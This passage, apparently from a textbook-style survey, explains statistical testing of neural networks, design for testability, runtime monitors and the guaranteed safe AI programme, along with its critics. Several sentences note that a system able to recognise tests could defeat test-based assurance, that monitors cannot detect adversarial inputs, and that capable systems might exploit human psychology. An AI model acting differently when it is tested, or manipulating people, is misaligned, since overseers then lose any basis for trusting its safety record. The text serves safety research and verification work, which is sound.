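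For testing, suppose each system in the class either passes or fails on each input. The VC dimension is the largest number d for which some set of d inputs can produce all 2^d patterns of passes and failures, each from some system in the class. For example, take all speed alarms that become louder above some threshold, when the correct threshold is 50 km/h. An alarm can be wrong at 40 if its threshold is too low, or at 60 if it is too high, but no threshold makes it wrong at both. The VC dimension of this class is 1, and if speeds are whole numbers, tests at 50 and 51 rule out every wrong alarm.

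The number of tests must grow with the VC dimension d. Suppose a system receives only the d inputs from the definition, all equally often, and a tester tries half of them. The class contains a system that passes all these tests and fails on all the remaining inputs, so it fails half the time in use.

This seems to contradict the zero-failure rule, under which about 3/p passed tests support a failure probability below p, however large the network is. But that rule applies to one network, which the developers fixed before anyone drew the tests. A test set for a whole class must work for every member at once. If the class has N members, the probability that any of those with a failure probability of p or more passes n random tests is at most N(1 − p)^n. To keep this below α, it is enough to have

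n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/α)) / p

A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 32 million bits, so there are at most 2^32,000,000 such networks, and ln N is about 22 million. The VC dimension is at most 32 million, because producing 2^d patterns requires at least 2^d different systems. With p = 0.0001 and α = 0.05, the formula gives about 2.2 × 10^11 tests, compared with 30,000 for a single fixed network. At ten pictures a second, the tests would take 700 years instead of 50 minutes. For a language model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters, the number of tests would be 50,000 times higher.

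This is a worst case because it allows for every possible setting of the parameters. Training probably never produces most of these settings, so a theory of which networks it does produce could greatly reduce N.

The difference between one network and a class matters whenever developers use the same tests repeatedly. If they train on the test pictures, the network may memorise the answers, and a pass is then very weak evidence that it will work on other pictures. If they instead keep the pictures secret and try up to 1,000 versions, stopping at the first that passes without an error, then N is 1,000 and about 99,000 tests are enough, 3.3 times as many as for one version. This works even if they change each version because the last one failed, provided that they learn only that it failed and not on which pictures. They could have written down in advance what they would try after one failure,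 after two, and so on, so there are still only 1,000 candidates. Testers therefore don't need new pictures for every version, as long as they plan for the number of attempts and reveal almost nothing about the results.

### Building systems that fit the hypotheses

Instead of looking for a test hypothesis that suits an existing network, developers can build a system that satisfies a hypothesis by design. Li and colleagues' way to make an autopilot determinate, computing each step only from the present state, amounts to applying a *transition function* π again and again:

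next state = π(present state, surroundings)

The autopilot may still choose between waiting and going first, but after choosing, it has to continue as if it had just started from its present state.

Any deterministic program, including a recurrent neural network, meets the condition if its whole memory counts as part of the state. But the condition makes testing easier only if the state is small and the tester can set it directly. A designer might limit an autopilot's state to position, speed and brake pressure. This can make the car easier to test but also less safe, because the autopilot would keep no record of a pedestrian who had just disappeared behind a van.

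*Monotone networks*, in which raising an input never lowers the output, make worst-case testing valid by design. One way to guarantee this property is to use ReLU neurons and allow no negative weights, because no layer can then turn an increase into a decrease. Suppose such a network receives the closing speed and the gap to an obstacle, with the sign of the gap reversed so that a higher number means more danger. If it brakes at 10 m/s with a gap of 20 metres, it also brakes at the same or a higher speed with the same or a smaller gap. With 100 speeds and 100 gaps there are 10,000 cases, but a tester can check that the network brakes whenever it should with at most 100 tests, by trying only the largest gap that requires braking at each speed.

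The restriction also prevents the network from learning exceptions, such as ignoring a gap reading of zero caused by a dirty sensor. It doesn't suit images either, because a brighter pixel does not mean more danger. Monotone networks could therefore replace a controller that receives a few meaningful numbers, but not the pedestrian detector.

If designers cannot make an assumption true, they can monitor whether it holds while the system runs. The self-driving example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes monitors that check whether the car is still in the conditions the designers assumed. If it is not, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of essential rules.

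The monitor has to be reliable too. Suppose testers have approved a network only for daylight, 5 per cent of drives continue after dark, and the monitor misses darkness in 1 per cent of those. The network then operates in untested conditions in one in 2,000 drives. If it often fails at night, no number of daylight tests can support a claim that it fails in only one in 10,000 drives. Monitors are also limited to conditions they can measure, such as darkness, which a light sensor detects, and no sensor detects that a picture is adversarial.

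Designing a system for testability can make it slower or cause it to reject some inputs. Thinking Machines' batch-invariant calculations took about 60 per cent longer in the company's speed test. The guard in the taxiway system rejected 17.9 per cent of the test pictures. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on the use. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop and take another picture, which is harder for a car at 100 km/h.

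### Proving safety relative to a world model

Sanjit Seshia and colleagues set out principles for verifying learned systems in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which Dalrymple and colleagues summarise. One principle is to specify the whole system instead of each component. Nobody can define formally which pictures contain a pedestrian, but "the car keeps at least one metre away from every pedestrian" is easy to write down if a model includes the pedestrians' positions.

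Engineers can then work backwards from this requirement to determine what each component must do. In the earlier example, a car at 15 m/s had to stop within 30 metres, so the network had to report an obstacle by the third picture. If pedestrians always come into view at least 40 metres away, the ninth picture is soon enough. Seshia and colleagues propose techniques for deriving such contracts automatically. The network's requirement then does not depend on a definition of a pedestrian picture, but someone still has to check whether the network meets it.

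Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Seshia, develop this approach into a general programme called *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a proof that a violation is impossible or a bound on its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide:

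| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for a few simple properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
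| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for failures using only inputs and outputs | 10: a proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to check |

By their account, only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. Level 8 requires a bound on how much of the state space remains unexplored after a finite time, and level 9 requires a proven upper bound on the probability of failure. The refund agent's first requirement comes close to the top of the scale for world models, since it held regardless of what the language model wrote or the identity service returned. But it concerned only the order of two tool calls, while most requirements about physical harm need a description of the world.

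The main argument for the programme is that testing has to assume that test inputs resemble those in use, and a system that recognises tests can defeat that assumption. A proof that covers every possible output holds whether or not the system recognises tests. Dalrymple and colleagues also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but it also shows that the programme needs a good world model. Bridge engineers had one in the physics of loads and materials, but there is no equally good theory of how drivers or chatbot users behave.

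### Disputes about the world model

Critics question whether a world model can be made accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so ε has to be about 3 × 10^-13 for this formula to support a rate of 10^-8 failures an hour. The formula is cautious because it treats every model error as an accident. Even so, showing directly that a model is this accurate would take as much data as testing the car, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as physics.

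They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a dangerous plan needs accurate predictions along only one course of events, while a guarantee has to cover all of them. People might also be unable to audit the dangerous system's own model. Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but some approaches assume much less than others. Random testing in actual use, for example, needs a representative sample and a good judge, but no theory of how pedestrians move.

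For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible actions and proving safety for all of them. Choosing that set is difficult. Suppose the braking car may take up to half a second to react and then decelerates at 5 m/s². If a pedestrian may step out five metres ahead at any moment, the car is guaranteed to stop in time only at speeds up to 5 m/s (18 km/h). If the model excludes such pedestrians, the car can go faster, but the proof no longer covers people who step out from behind parked vans.

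Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that its supporters overstate what it can do for AI. His first objection is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. He adds that a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not apply to the running model, which uses rounded numbers. The 2026 competition results support the point about scale, since no network in the competition had more than 1,000 neurons. But the objection does not apply to checks on a model's outputs, such as tool calls, because these checks do not involve the parameters.

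A stronger objection is that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. For example, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds estimates would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more modest version, a machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. This seems feasible because a program can check an order against a list, but the guarantee would not cover harmful sequences missing from the list.

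Some critics think the programme promises a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may contain probabilities, so the aim is a measurable level of risk. The position paper supports this reading, since its definition explicitly allows probabilistic bounds. The reply does not answer the objection about the world model, because a bound of one in a million also depends on that model being right.

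*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online post by one of the paper's co-authors, suggests using the approach for systems that may be too dangerous for people to interact with directly, because they could model and exploit human psychology. A critic commenting on the post asks how anyone could construct a model that includes everything human psychology might do. If the answer is to restrict such systems to tasks with formally checkable results, the critic asks what share of economically valuable work that leaves, which is probably the most important practical question about the programme. Another commenter thinks most of the proposals are immature or depend on very capable AI, but defends the idea of using AI to improve software security.

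Software is a promising place to start because its world model can be small. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C into Rust. The specification requires that both versions behave the same way and that the Rust version be free of certain security flaws. The world model contains only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Requiring equivalence also means that nobody has to write down what the program is for, although the translation will preserve any mistakes in its logic.

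### What exists by 2026

The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes what the speaker calls a toy example. A network had learned to add numbers, and an automatic tool extracted its algorithm as a Python program. The researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The proof applies to the extracted program, so users benefit only if they run that program instead of the network. The proof also depends on addition having an exact specification. A program extracted from the pedestrian network might be easier to read, but there would still be no formula to prove it against. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

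Larger systems cover parts of the programme. ScenicProver's result of 94.59 per cent for emergency braking shows how far its bounds are from 10^-8, and CaMeLoT models an agent's plan but almost nothing of the world outside it. The verifier is improving fastest because AI tools can now write some of the proofs and a simple program can check them, but the world model and the specification have no such independent check.

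*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn their world models and verify them at the same time. It is a research agenda, not a finished system. According to the paper, current methods for verifying during training need an accurate model of the safety-relevant surroundings, need fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large problems. In the proposed loop, a language model writes a small program that describes an unfamiliar environment, a model checker such as Storm checks the program against the specification, and the language model uses any counterexamples to revise it. The agent then acts, collects new data and repeats the process.

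The model checker in this loop checks plans only against the rules in the program, so it cannot find a wall that the program omits, which is why Aguilar Martín's cart got stuck. Delgrange proposes to estimate how reliable the learned model is in each region and to treat poorly explored regions as uncertified. In one example, a delivery robot discovers a warehouse shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but it has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier should not certify that route. The same rule would probably have stopped the cart before it reached the wall, but it would also keep an agent off safe routes until someone had collected enough data on them.
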